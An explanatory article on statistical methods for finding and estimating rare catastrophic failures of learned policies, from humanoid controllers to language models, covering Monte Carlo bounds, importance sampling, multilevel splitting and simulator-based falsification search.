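# Search strategies for finding rare catastrophic behaviors in learned policies

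## What a search for rare failures is asked to deliver

In machine learning, a policy is a learned rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The controller that keeps a walking robot upright is a policy, and so is a language model that answers prompts. Developers usually test a policy by running it on many typical inputs. This works well for common faults but can easily miss one that occurs once in a million runs. Ordinary testing is therefore not enough when such a fault could kill someone, and researchers have tried very different kinds of search to supplement it. Some look for a single input that causes a failure, while others estimate how often failures happen.

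A rollout is one complete run of the policy from a starting condition or prompt. The input distribution specifies how likely each starting condition or prompt is. The failure probability is the chance that a rollout whose input is drawn from that distribution ends in a failure defined beforehand. This probability depends on the distribution. For example, a robot that never falls on a dry floor may fall constantly on ice.

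In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a policy to keep a simulated humanoid with 21 degrees of freedom on its feet. Each rollout starts from a standing pose drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and counts as a failure if the humanoid's head drops below a set height. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) give a language model a prompt and let it write an answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A program scores the finished answer, and a score at or above a threshold counts as a failure. In one of their experiments, the prompt asks for a story and the failure is a toxic story.

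The judge is the program or model that decides whether an output counts as a failure. Head height is easy to judge, but toxicity is harder, and a slightly stricter threshold gives the same language model a higher failure probability. The input distribution is also harder to specify for language. The experimenters wrote the distribution of the humanoid's poses, while a chatbot's prompts come from whatever people type at the time. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing the prompt, so each of their failure probabilities applies to a single prompt.

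### Three different tasks

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers methods for testing cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines, and distinguishes three tasks. In its notation, *x* is the whole sequence of disturbances in a run and *p*(*x*) is how likely that sequence is. For the humanoid, *x* could be the starting pose plus any shoves along the way.

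- Falsification: find any *x* that makes the system fail.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all the *x* that make the system fail, find the one with the highest *p*(*x*).
- Failure probability estimation: compute the probability that the system fails when *x* follows *p*.

An input that solves the falsification task is a counterexample. It proves that failure is possible, which is enough for many purposes. An engineer can replay it, find the bug and fix it, or feed it back into training. But a counterexample doesn't show how often the policy fails. If one humanoid policy falls from one pose in fifty and another falls from one in ten billion, a good enough search returns a single fall for each, and an engineer can't tell from the two recordings which policy falls more often.

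The time a search takes to find a failure depends on how it picks its trials, so a failure that took a week to find isn't necessarily rarer than one that took a minute. Uesato and colleagues show that if a tester knew the chance of failure from every starting condition, the fastest way to produce a failure would be to run the single worst condition over and over. The success rate of that search would measure the chance of failure from the worst starting condition, not the average across all of them. Similarly, if an optimizer picked its own million trials and none of them failed, that would not bound the failure probability, because the trials were not a sample from the input distribution.

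Most-likely failure analysis does use the probabilities, which makes it look closer to an estimate than it is. It ranks failures against each other; it doesn't add them up. Language shows the gap best. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability one half at its turn, has a total probability of about one in 10³⁰. Even the likeliest harmful answer can be that improbable while harmful answers as a class, all the different wordings together, turn up once in 100,000 tries. (For the humanoid the mismatch is starker still. Poses vary continuously, so *p*(*x*) is a density, and any exact pose has probability zero.)

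Corso and colleagues link probability estimation to acceptance and certification, when someone must decide whether a system is safe enough to use. A counterexample can settle that decision only if no failures are acceptable.

### Chance in the input and chance in the policy

A language model will usually write different answers if it is run twice on the same prompt, because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. So a rollout can fail because the prompt makes failure likely, or because the model happened to sample a bad answer to a prompt it usually handles well.

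Uesato and colleagues write the outcome of a rollout as *c*(*X*, *Z*), which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *X* is the starting condition, which the tester can choose. *Z* is all the other randomness, in the policy and in its surroundings, which the tester can neither observe nor control. Each starting condition *x* therefore has its own probability of failure, *f*(*x*), and the overall failure probability is the average of *f*(*x*) over the input distribution. Corso and colleagues instead include every source of chance in the disturbances, so that *x* fully determines the run. This is convenient for a simulator that can replay its own random numbers, but less so for a system that somebody else operates.

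An overall failure probability of one in a million can arise in different ways. One prompt in a million might produce a harmful answer every time, every prompt might do so once in a million tries, or one prompt in a thousand might do so once in a thousand tries. A clever search over prompts will do very well in the first case. It is useless in the second because all prompts are equally risky, so the tester has to sample answers instead.

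The difference also matters when testers decide how to use a fixed number of rollouts. Suppose they can run a million, and they collect 1,000 prompts and sample 1,000 answers to each. If one prompt in a million triggers the failure, the chance that their set includes such a prompt is about 0.1%, and sampling more answers per prompt doesn't raise it. Sampling one answer to each of a million fresh prompts takes the same number of rollouts but would have about a 63% chance of catching the failure.

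### Local search, global search and coverage

Recording only whether the humanoid fell gives a search little guidance, because almost every trial has the same result. Most search methods therefore replace the yes-or-no outcome with a score that drops as the run gets closer to failure. Corso and colleagues report that a common choice for collisions is the miss distance, the gap between two vehicles at their closest approach. For the humanoid, the lowest head height during a rollout would serve the same purpose.

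Local search starts from one candidate input and improves it in small steps. For example, it might repeatedly bend the knee a little further, keeping each change that makes the head dip lower. With text, a step might swap one word of the prompt. Gradient methods need access to the policy's internals to compute the best direction for the next step, while mutation methods only need to run the policy. Both can get stuck at a local minimum, an input that no small change makes more dangerous, even though a far more dangerous input exists elsewhere.

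Global search spreads its trials over the whole input space to find separate regions of failure. Corso and colleagues prefer algorithms that can escape local minima, and they describe hybrids in which a global routine identifies suspicious regions and a local one searches each for the worst case. Global search is difficult because the space of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run. If a shove can come from any of ten directions at each of 50 time steps, there are 10⁵⁰ possible sequences.

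Coverage is the degree to which a search gives every region of failure a real chance of being sampled. Corso and colleagues describe geometric proxies for it. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the input space that contains no test point. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, over all regions, between a region's share of the test points and its share of the total volume. Both make sense in a few dimensions, but a grid with ten settings for each of the humanoid's 21 degrees of freedom has 10²¹ points. Testing them all would take about 32,000 years at a billion rollouts a second, and the grid could still miss a failure region narrower than its spacing. A search that fills the space evenly can also spend nearly all of its trials on inputs that almost never occur, because a region's volume doesn't determine its probability.

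### What it costs to count

Plain Monte Carlo estimates the failure rate without a search. It runs the policy on inputs drawn at random from the input distribution and divides the number of failures by the number of runs. It needs no cost function or theory of where the failures are, and if the runs are independent, the error in its estimate is easy to calculate.

If a policy's true failure probability is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*np*) for small *p*. That chance falls to 5% when *np* equals ln 20, or about 3. Any failure probability above 3/*n* would therefore have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on *p*. After 3,000 runs without a failure, a tester can rule out failure rates above one in a thousand at that confidence level, but not lower rates.

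Uesato and colleagues say that at least 1/*ε* runs are needed for any confidence that the failure rate is below *ε*. In their example, a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving has to test for at least 100 million miles. Even then, a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing the test without a crash, and the 3/*n* rule requires 300 million crash-free miles.

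The number of clean runs required depends heavily on the formula used. For the same situation, Corso and colleagues give a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of bounded quantities. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, this bound requires about 1.8 trillion clean runs, while the direct calculation requires 3 million. Hoeffding's inequality is valid but very loose for rare events, because it does not account for how little an outcome varies when it is almost always zero.

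The bound also holds only if the testing is sound. If the judge misses half of all failures, the correct bound is 6/*n*. If the developers patch the policy after each failure and rerun the same inputs until everything passes, the final clean record is no longer a random sample and the rule doesn't apply.

Bounding a failure probability takes fewer runs than measuring it. If a policy fails with probability *p*, the expected number of failures in *n* runs is *np*, with a standard deviation of about √(*np*) when failures are rare. The relative error of the estimate is therefore about 1/√(*np*). Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 observed failures, or about 100 million runs if the policy fails once per million.

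| True failure probability | Clean runs needed for a 95% upper bound at this level | Runs needed for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion |

Liu and colleagues mention about a million samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000. That many samples would contain about ten failures on average, which by the same formula gives a relative error of about 32%. This is plenty to tell whether the rate is nearer to one in 10,000 or one in a million.

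Uesato and colleagues formalize this looser kind of accuracy by requiring the estimate to lie within a factor *ρ* of the truth with a probability of at least 1 − *δ*. For a factor of two and a probability of 95%, a dozen expected failures are enough. A separate requirement is calibration, which means that stated error ranges contain the true value as often as they should, such as 95% of the time for 95% ranges. A range from zero to 3/*n* can be well calibrated even when its upper end is a thousand times the true rate. An estimate from a more sophisticated method can look precise but be poorly calibrated. Checking for this requires a case in which the true rate is known, which often means that someone has already run enough ordinary trials to count failures directly. Methods such as importance sampling, which draws from a distribution richer in failures and then reweights the results, are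 meant to avoid running that many trials.

A failure rate of one in a million would hardly matter for a system that ran a few hundred times a year, but it matters for ChatGPT, which received more than 3 billion user messages a day in August 2025, according to a company figure reported in Maginative's *ChatGPT Nears 700 Million Weekly Users*. Khaberni's *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), citing a newspaper report, still gave about 3 billion in September 2026. The count may well be higher by now, since *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) put the weekly users of OpenAI's products at more than one billion.

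In a deployed system that handles 3 billion messages a day, a harmful answer with a probability of one in a million per message occurs about 3,000 times a day, or twice a minute. A developer who had tested a million representative prompts without a failure could rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates that would produce more than 9,000 harmful answers a day. To lower that bound to one a day, the developer would have to test 9 billion prompts without a failure, as many as the system handles in three days.

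## What probability theory guarantees and what it does not

A tester who can't run 100 million rollouts can test failure-prone inputs more often than they occur in ordinary use, then correct for the oversampling. Suppose a walking robot meets ice on one day in 1,000 and falls only on ice. A tester who runs half the trials on ice will see 500 times as many falls as in ordinary use, so each fall should count as 1/500 of a fall. Importance sampling makes this correction separately for every input.

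### The importance sampling identity

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* under the input distribution, and *f*(*x*) the chance that the policy fails on it. The failure probability *P* is a sum over all inputs:

*P* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *f*(*x*)

Now take any other distribution *q*(*x*), the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing each term by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

*P* = Σ *q*(*x*) · [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] · *f*(*x*)

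The second line is an average over inputs drawn from *q*. So the tester draws *n* inputs from *q*, runs the policy once on each, gives every failure the weight *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) and every success zero, and divides the total by *n*. Over many repetitions the results average out to exactly *P*. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. (For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities.)

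The tester must be able to compute *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*) for each input drawn. The proposal must also give nonzero probability to every failure that can occur under *p*, a condition Uesato and colleagues state as *p*(*x*)*f*(*x*) = 0 wherever *q*(*x*) = 0. If the proposal leaves out a region of failure, that region's terms are missing from the second sum, and the estimate converges to *P* minus their contribution as the tester adds samples.

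This condition is weak because a proposal can satisfy it while visiting some region only once in 10¹⁵ draws, and nobody will ever draw enough samples to expect to reach that region.

### The proposal with no error at all

Unbiased estimates can still vary widely, and how much they vary depends heavily on the choice of *q*. The variance of one weighted outcome is Σ *p*(*x*)²*f*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) − *P*². Uesato and colleagues prove that this variance is smallest when *q*(*x*) is proportional to *p*(*x*)·√*f*(*x*), which gives a variance of (Σ *p*(*x*)√*f*(*x*))² − *P*².

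If the input fully determines the outcome, *f*(*x*) is always 0 or 1 and this variance is zero. The best proposal is then the input distribution restricted to the failures. Every draw fails and every weight equals *P*, so one rollout gives *P* exactly. But building this proposal requires already knowing *P*, because its probabilities must be divided by *P* to add up to one. Practical methods are designed to approximate it.

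When the policy itself behaves randomly, some error remains. The formula gives very different savings for the three ways, described earlier, in which a policy can fail once in a million rollouts:

| How the failures arise | Plain runs for a 10% error | Runs with the best proposal |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt in a million always fails | 100 million | 1 |
| One prompt in 1,000 fails once in 1,000 tries | 100 million | 100,000 |
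| Every prompt fails once in a million tries | 100 million | 100 million |

In the last row the best proposal over prompts is the original distribution, so it saves nothing.

### Fitting a proposal with the cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method looks for the best proposal within some convenient family, such as normal distributions with an adjustable centre and spread. It needs a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, and it proceeds in rounds:

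1. Draw a batch of inputs from the current proposal, starting with the input distribution itself, and score the runs.
2. Set a temporary threshold that a modest share of the batch passes, say the top tenth.
3. Refit the family to the inputs that passed, weighting each one by *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) so that the fit follows the input distribution and not the last proposal.
4. Repeat with the new proposal and a higher threshold until the threshold reaches real failure.
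5. Draw a fresh sample from the final proposal and compute the weighted estimate.

The refitting step minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of failing inputs, *p*\*(*x*), and the proposal, *q*(*x*). This divergence is the average of ln[*p*\*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] over inputs drawn from *p*\*. It is zero when the two distributions match exactly and grows as the proposal gives the failures less probability. In the normal family, the minimizer has the same mean and covariance as the failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) uses this result throughout.

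The true divergence is infinite if the proposal cannot reach some of the failures, but the algorithm estimates it from the inputs it has drawn, so a failure region that no batch has hit adds nothing to the estimate. The proposal can also fit poorly because of the family of distributions it is chosen from. A single bell curve fitted to two distant clusters of failures either covers the safe inputs between them too or covers only one cluster.

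### How many samples importance sampling needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, show that accurately estimating a rare probability takes roughly *e*^*D* samples, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence just defined. Estimates are usually wrong with far fewer samples and usually right with far more. The more ln[*p*\*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] varies from one failure to another, the less sharp this threshold is. For plain Monte Carlo, *q* is the input distribution, so *D* equals ln(1/*P*) and *e*^*D* is 1/*P*, the average number of samples needed to see one failure.

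Beh and colleagues replace the approximate threshold with an exact condition. The relative error goes to zero if and only if the weight of a failure, taken as it would naturally occur and divided by *P*, becomes negligible next to the number of samples. This condition depends on the weights of the failures that occur in real use, including those the tester has never seen, so the weights of the failures drawn in testing are not enough to check it.

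A good proposal can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Beh and colleagues analyze a case where the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the policy fails whenever one particular combination of them exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises and *P* shrinks toward zero, the divergence of the best normal proposal settles at about 0.42. Since *e*^0.42 is about 1.5, the required sample size stops growing as failures get rarer, while for plain Monte Carlo it grows without limit.

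That result assumes the tester knows which combination of inputs is dangerous. Suppose the threshold lies five standard deviations out, so that *P* is about one in 3.5 million, and the proposal has the right distance and spread but points 30 degrees off. The formula that Beh and colleagues derive for such errors gives a divergence of about 14.7, which corresponds to a sample size of about 2.4 million and removes nearly all the advantage over plain Monte Carlo. They also conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain Monte Carlo may converge faster than even the best normal proposal, because that proposal occasionally produces extremely large weights.

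Nobody knows *D* in a real test, so practitioners look at the weights they have. They usually summarize them with the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², which estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. It is 1,000 for a thousand equal weights, but falls to about four if one weight grows as large as the other 999 together. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) relates the effective sample size to another measure of distance, the χ²-divergence. In large samples the effective sample size is about *n*/(1 + χ²), and an accurate estimate is guaranteed when *n* is much larger than 1 + χ².

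Guarantees based on squared weights tend to require more samples than necessary. In one of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples, each sample is 100 tosses of a fair coin, reweighted to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Their formula gives a required sample size of about 3,700, though this could be off by a factor of 50 in either direction. The variance formula, which uses squared weights, gives about 2.8 million.

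A variance computed from the sample has the opposite, more dangerous fault. In the same coin example, the estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout, even at sample sizes where the actual error was large. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that for any tolerance the tester picks, there is a sample size by which the test will probably declare success on every problem, however hard. The sample size in their proof is far too large to reach in practice (about 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1), so the coin example is the more practical warning.

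### Splitting one rare event into several common ones

Splitting avoids weights. It needs the same kind of score as the cross-entropy method, and relies on the fact that a run can't reach a high score without passing all the lower ones. For levels *L*₁ < *L*₂ < … < *L*ₘ, where *L*ₘ is the failure threshold,

*P* = Pr(score ≥ *L*₁) · Pr(score ≥ *L*₂ given *L*₁) · … · Pr(score ≥ *L*ₘ given *L*ₘ₋₁).

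Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, trace the idea to physicists of the 1950s who studied particle transmission and the shapes of long molecules. The adaptive version sets the levels as it goes:

1. Draw *N* inputs, called particles, from the input distribution and score them.
2. Set the first level so that a fixed share of the particles, such as the top tenth, lies above it.
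3. Discard the rest and refill the population to *N* by copying survivors at random.
4. Move each copy by small random steps that respect the input distribution, rejecting any step that takes it back below the level. This keeps the copies from being exact duplicates.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new population until the next level would pass the failure threshold.
6. Multiply the surviving shares together, using for the last factor the share of particles that fail.

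Suppose the failure probability is one in a million, split into six levels of probability 0.1 each, and the tester uses 1,000 particles at each level. Counting survivors at one level gives a relative variance of (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. If the levels are independent, the six variances add up to about 0.054, so the relative error is √0.054, or about 23%. This takes about 6,000 particles, plus the small moves between levels. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

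Evenly spaced levels are best. With two levels of one in 1,000 instead, one particle would survive each round on average, and each factor would have an error of about 100%. Cérou and Guyader mention keeping three quarters of the particles each round, which takes about 48 rounds in this example and reduces the error to about 13%.

The calculation above is idealized, because it treats the population at each level as a fresh independent sample of everything above that level. In this idealized case, Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased no matter how many particles the algorithm discards at each step. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, prove that its distribution approaches a normal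 distribution as the population grows, which justifies the usual confidence intervals. For the non-idealized version, which uses copies and small moves, Cérou and Guyader show that the estimate also converges, and that choosing the levels on the fly is as precise in the limit as knowing the best levels in advance.

These results apply to very large populations. With 1,000 particles, the copies made in step 3 start where their parents were and may still be close to them when the next round begins. The error then depends on how far the small moves carry the copies from their parents. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, knew of no proof that splitting stays efficient once the analysis includes these moves. Some variants for language models avoid the moves. Liu and colleagues, for example, copy half-written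 answers and let the model continue each copy at random. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, keep the moves but make them in the model's internal activations.

### A precise estimate that is ten times too low

Suppose a policy fails in two separate regions of its input space, A and B, and nowhere else. The tester knows about A and has built a proposal around it:

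| Region | True probability | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (always fails) | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 |
| B (always fails) | 0.000009 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| Everything else (never fails) | 0.99999 | 0.49999 | 2 |

The true failure probability is one in 100,000, and nine tenths of it comes from region B. The proposal can sample from both regions, so importance sampling is unbiased.

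In 1,000 draws, the chance that none lands in B is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000, or about 99%. About 500 draws land in A, each with a weight of two millionths, so the estimate is about one in a million, which is ten times too low. The standard error computed from the sample is about 3%, so the tester would report a 95% range of roughly 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. In the remaining 1% of tests, a draw lands in B and adds 0.9/1,000 to the estimate, making it about 90 times too high. The estimator is unbiased only in the sense that these rare overestimates exactly balance the common underestimates on average.

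The usual checks don't help. The 500 or so failures all have equal weights, so their effective sample size is about 500. Chatterjee and Diaconis propose another diagnostic, the largest weight's average share of the total, and suggest taking a value below a threshold such as 1% as a sign of convergence. Here the share is about 0.2%, which passes. They also give a counterexample to their own diagnostic with the same structure, in which one outcome holds half of the true probability but is rarely drawn from the proposal.

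When B is included, the divergence between the failures and the proposal is about 10.1, so even a rough answer takes around 24,000 samples. With 1,000 draws, the effective sample size computed from the true distribution of failures is 0.012. Reaching a 10% error would take about 8.1 million draws, compared with 10 million for plain Monte Carlo. Building the proposal around A therefore saves only about a fifth of the draws, even though half of the draws it produces end in failure.

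*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that this happens in a much less contrived setting. The policy fails if its single input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, is above *γ* or below −*kγ*, with *k* between 0 and 3. The tester centres a normal proposal on *γ*. As *γ* grows, the true relative error grows exponentially, but the estimate concentrates tightly around the probability of the upper region alone, and the error computed from the sample remains modest. With *γ* = 4 and *k* = 0.9, the lower region accounts for five sixths of the risk, but only about one in 70 trillion draws from the proposal lands there.

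They also ran a test with two input variables and two places where failure is most likely. At one setting the failure probability was 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴, far too small for plain sampling, so they computed the reference value by importance sampling with full knowledge of the failure region. The cross-entropy method with a single normal distribution found only one of the two places, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though its apparent relative error was under 5% at most settings. The method did well with a mixture of two normal distributions. Adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30–40% too low.

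Splitting can also miss region B if the score rises gradually on the way to A, while B is an isolated pocket surrounded by ordinary scores. In the idealized algorithm, once the level is so high that only one input in 1,000 passes, B makes up 0.9% of what remains, so about nine of 1,000 fresh particles would land there. A real run starts with 1,000 ordinary draws, which have a 0.9% chance of including anything in B. After that it only copies survivors and moves them slightly, and small moves can't cross the low-scoring ground around B. The result is again close to one in a million.

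Importance sampling is guaranteed to be efficient only if it accounts for every part of the failure region. Arief and colleagues use dominating points to do this. A dominating point is typically the most likely failure in its own part of the input space, and a full set of them covers the whole failure region. If the proposal is a mixture with one component centred on each dominating point, the relative error grows only slowly as failures get rarer. If even one point is missing, the guarantee no longer holds. When a policy's inner workings are too complicated to analyze, testers cannot find the complete set.

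### What mixing in plain samples repairs

A common precaution is to draw some of the samples from the original input distribution, *p*. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, describe a proposal that samples from the targeted distribution with probability α and from *p* with probability 1 − α. The proposal's probability at any input *x* is at least (1 − α)*p*(*x*), so no importance weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). If half of the samples come from *p*, the limit is 2.

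Making half the draws plain prevents absurd estimates. If the targeted proposal in the example gave region B a probability of one in a billion, a draw from B would have a weight of 9,000, and a test of 1,000 draws that hit B once would estimate the failure probability at 9. When half the draws are plain, each hit can add at most 0.002 to the estimate.

But in the original example, switching half of the 1,000 draws to plain ones still leaves about a 99% chance of missing region B, and the estimate is usually still one in a million. The tester does gain a valid bound, because the plain half is an ordinary random sample. If those 500 draws contain no failure, the 3/*n* rule puts the failure probability below about 0.6% with 95% confidence, which is correct but 600 times higher than the actual rate. The other 500 draws can't lower this bound without some assumption about the places where neither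 half found anything.

Dietrich and colleagues prove a bound that uses all the draws together. Ordinary binomial bounds don't apply to weighted outcomes, so they adapt an inequality for bounded quantities. With confidence 1 − *β*, the failure probability is at most

estimate + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*n*) + 7 ln(2/*β*)/(3(*n* − 1)) · 1/(1 − α),

where *V* is the variance of the weighted outcomes in the sample. For the 1,000 mixed draws the estimate and the square root are negligible, but the last term alone is about 1.7%, worse than the 0.6% from the plain half. At 95% confidence the last term is never less than about 8.6/*n*, so this method can't certify a failure rate lower than a failure-free plain test of the same size could.

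Dietrich and colleagues' bound is more useful when failures are common enough to show up. The binomial bound is then limited by random error in the observed failure rate, which shrinks only as 1/√*n*. In simulations of a car braking behind another, the gap between their bound and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/*n*, compared with about 1/√*n* for the binomial bound.

### From a single failure to a bound

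An optimizer that searches for failures returns one or more failing inputs. These can give a lower bound on the failure probability if the tester can work out how likely they are. If a prompt makes up one in ten million of a chatbot's messages and triggers a harmful answer half the time in repeated runs, the failure probability is at least one in 20 million. Further failing prompts raise this bound. However, the bound can be almost worthless when each input is very unlikely. For continuous inputs, the tester would have to show that a whole neighbourhood around the failing point also fails.

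Importance sampling gives a lower bound more easily. The estimate is never negative, and its average is *P*, or less if the proposal misses some failures. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the estimate exceeds 20*P* is at most 5%, so dividing it by 20 gives a valid 95% lower bound, however bad the proposal. In the two-region example, this bound is usually one in 20 million, which is low but correct. No similar method gives an upper bound, because an estimate that is almost always near zero and very rarely enormous can have any average.

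An upper bound has to cover inputs that nobody has tried. An optimizer's trials are not a random sample, so the tester needs an assumption about how results on tested inputs extend to untested ones.

Arief and colleagues assume a property called orthogonal monotonicity. Each input is a list of non-negative numbers, and if the policy fails on one list, it also fails on every list that is at least as large in every entry. For a car following another, the numbers might be how hard the leading car brakes and how slippery the road is. If the following car copes with some combination of the two, then by this assumption it also copes with every combination in which neither number is larger.

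If a car that passes a test would also pass under any milder conditions, a single well-chosen test can be very informative. Suppose braking and slipperiness are independent, and a tester picks a level of each that real traffic exceeds once in 10,000 occasions. If the car passes at that combination, it can fail only when at least one of the two is worse, which happens about twice in 10,000 occasions. Random testing would need 15,000 runs without a failure to establish the same bound. Each further pass rules out failures in another rectangle of milder conditions. The region outside all the rectangles contains every possible failure, so its probability is an upper bound on *P*.

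Computing that probability is another rare-event problem, but an easier one, because the region is known and the tester no longer has to run the policy. It can still be difficult. In the two-variable test, the jagged boundary of the rectangles produced 64 dominating points, while the true failure region had two. The bound was valid but up to about 100 times too high compared with the improved method, and at the rarest setting its relative error exceeded 500%.

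The improved method trains a neural network to separate failures from successes, then adjusts the network's threshold until everything outside the rectangles counts as failure. The network may flag safe inputs, but under the monotonicity assumption it can't miss a dangerous one. An optimization routine then finds the dominating points of the smoother region one by one, and importance sampling uses a mixture centred on all of them. In the test, the method found two dominating points, the correct number, and reduced the relative error to about 40%. The initial samples came from the same single-normal cross-entropy runs whose estimates were 50% too low.

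Arief and colleagues say an estimator has an efficiency certificate if it gets within a chosen relative error of the failure rate *P*, with a chosen confidence, using a number of samples that grows only as a power of ln(1/*P*). Going from a failure rate of one in a million to one in a trillion doubles that logarithm, but multiplies the number of samples plain Monte Carlo needs by a million. Their own method has what they call a relaxed certificate, which keeps the limit on underestimating *P* but drops the limit on overestimating it. A poorly trained network therefore loosens the upper bound on *P* but doesn't invalidate it.

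The guarantee requires monotonicity and a known input distribution, which must be normal in the original version of the method. Arief and colleagues acknowledge that tasks without monotonicity get no guarantee, and suggest that a learned transformation of the inputs may restore it. Language model prompts have no obvious scale on which one is more extreme than another in every respect. Even a driving policy can violate monotonicity. For example, a car might handle emergency braking well but ignore a very gentle stop because its software treats the slow change as sensor noise. A tester who assumed monotonicity would then wrongly conclude from the successful emergency test that the gentle stop was safe.

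## Simulator experiments that search for single failures

A tester who wants only one failing run can use ordinary optimization, without weights or proposal distributions, to find the input that minimizes a score such as the miss distance.

Requirements that don't involve collisions, such as "the car stays below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds", need a different score. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about signals over time, and a standard calculation turns each requirement into a number called its robustness. Here the robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in those 20 seconds, which is positive if the car meets the requirement and negative if it violates it.

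When several conditions must all hold, the robustness is the smallest of their margins, which can mislead the search if the units differ. Suppose the engine must also stay below 4,750 rpm, and a run peaks at a speed of 110 and 4,700 rpm. The margins are 10 and 50, so the search tries to raise the speed, even though the speed was about 8% below its limit and the engine only about 1% below. Corso and colleagues discuss rescaling the signals, but this requires knowing their ranges beforehand.

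### Small steps and restarts

Gradient search needs derivatives of the simulator as well as the policy, and a black-box simulator provides neither. Evolutionary search, a mutation method, keeps a population of inputs, say 50 braking patterns for the car in front, and discards the safest ones each round. It then combines pairs of the remaining patterns, randomly changes the new patterns and runs them in the simulator. Corso and colleagues say these methods are not guaranteed to converge but can work well in very large input spaces.

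Simulated annealing improves a single input but sometimes accepts a worse one, which lets it escape a local minimum. It accepts a step that raises the score by Δ with probability e^(−*β*Δ). A step that widens the miss distance by 10 metres has a 37% chance of being accepted when *β* is 0.1 per metre, but only about a one in 22,000 chance when *β* is 1 per metre. Raising *β* over time lets the search explore widely before it converges on a minimum.

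The simplest way to make a local search global is to restart it from many random inputs. Suppose a local search reaches a particular failure from 1% of all starting inputs. About 300 restarts will find it with 95% probability, which takes 15,000 simulations if each search needs 50. If only one starting input in a million leads to the failure, a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3 million restarts.

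### Bayesian optimization

When each simulation is slow, it pays to think harder about which one to run next. Bayesian optimization does this with a surrogate model, a cheap predictor of the score:

1. Run a few inputs spread over the space and record their scores.
2. Fit the surrogate to these results. For every untested input, it gives a predicted score and a standard deviation that expresses how uncertain the prediction is.
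3. Use an acquisition rule, a formula that combines the two numbers, to choose the most promising untested input.
4. Run the simulator on that input, add the result to the data and return to step 2.

The usual surrogate is a Gaussian process, which treats scores at nearby inputs as correlated. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a correlation of *r* = e^(−*d*/*ℓ*), where *d* is the distance between two inputs and *ℓ* is a chosen length scale. After a single test, the prediction at another input moves a fraction *r* of the way from its starting value to the observed score, and the standard deviation there is multiplied by √(1 − *r*²). The standard deviation falls by about 20% at half a length scale from the test, where *r* is 0.61, but by only about 0.1% at three length scales.

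A common acquisition rule next tests the input with the lowest value of the predicted score minus *λ* standard deviations. Suppose the surrogate predicts a miss distance of 40 metres for input A, with a standard deviation of 5, and 60 metres for input B, with a standard deviation of 30. With *λ* = 2, the values are 30 for A and 0 for B, so the rule picks B, the less familiar input. With *λ* = 0.5, they are 37.5 and 45, so it picks A.

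The method weakens in high dimensions because most inputs are far apart. If each input variable runs from 0 to 1, the average distance between two random points is about 0.5 in two dimensions and about 4.1 in 100 dimensions (two disturbances at each of 50 time steps, for example). With a length scale of 0.5, the typical correlation drops from 35% to 0.03%. The surrogate then predicts much the same score, with much the same uncertainty, at nearly every untested input, so the acquisition rule does little better than chance. The computing time for fitting a Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so fitting soon becomes slow as tests are added.

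Corso and colleagues describe two partial remedies. One fits a coarse surrogate model to the whole space and separate local models to promising regions, leaving a region when the scores found there stop improving. The other searches a random low-dimensional subspace, which helps if only a few directions affect the score.

### Adaptive stress testing

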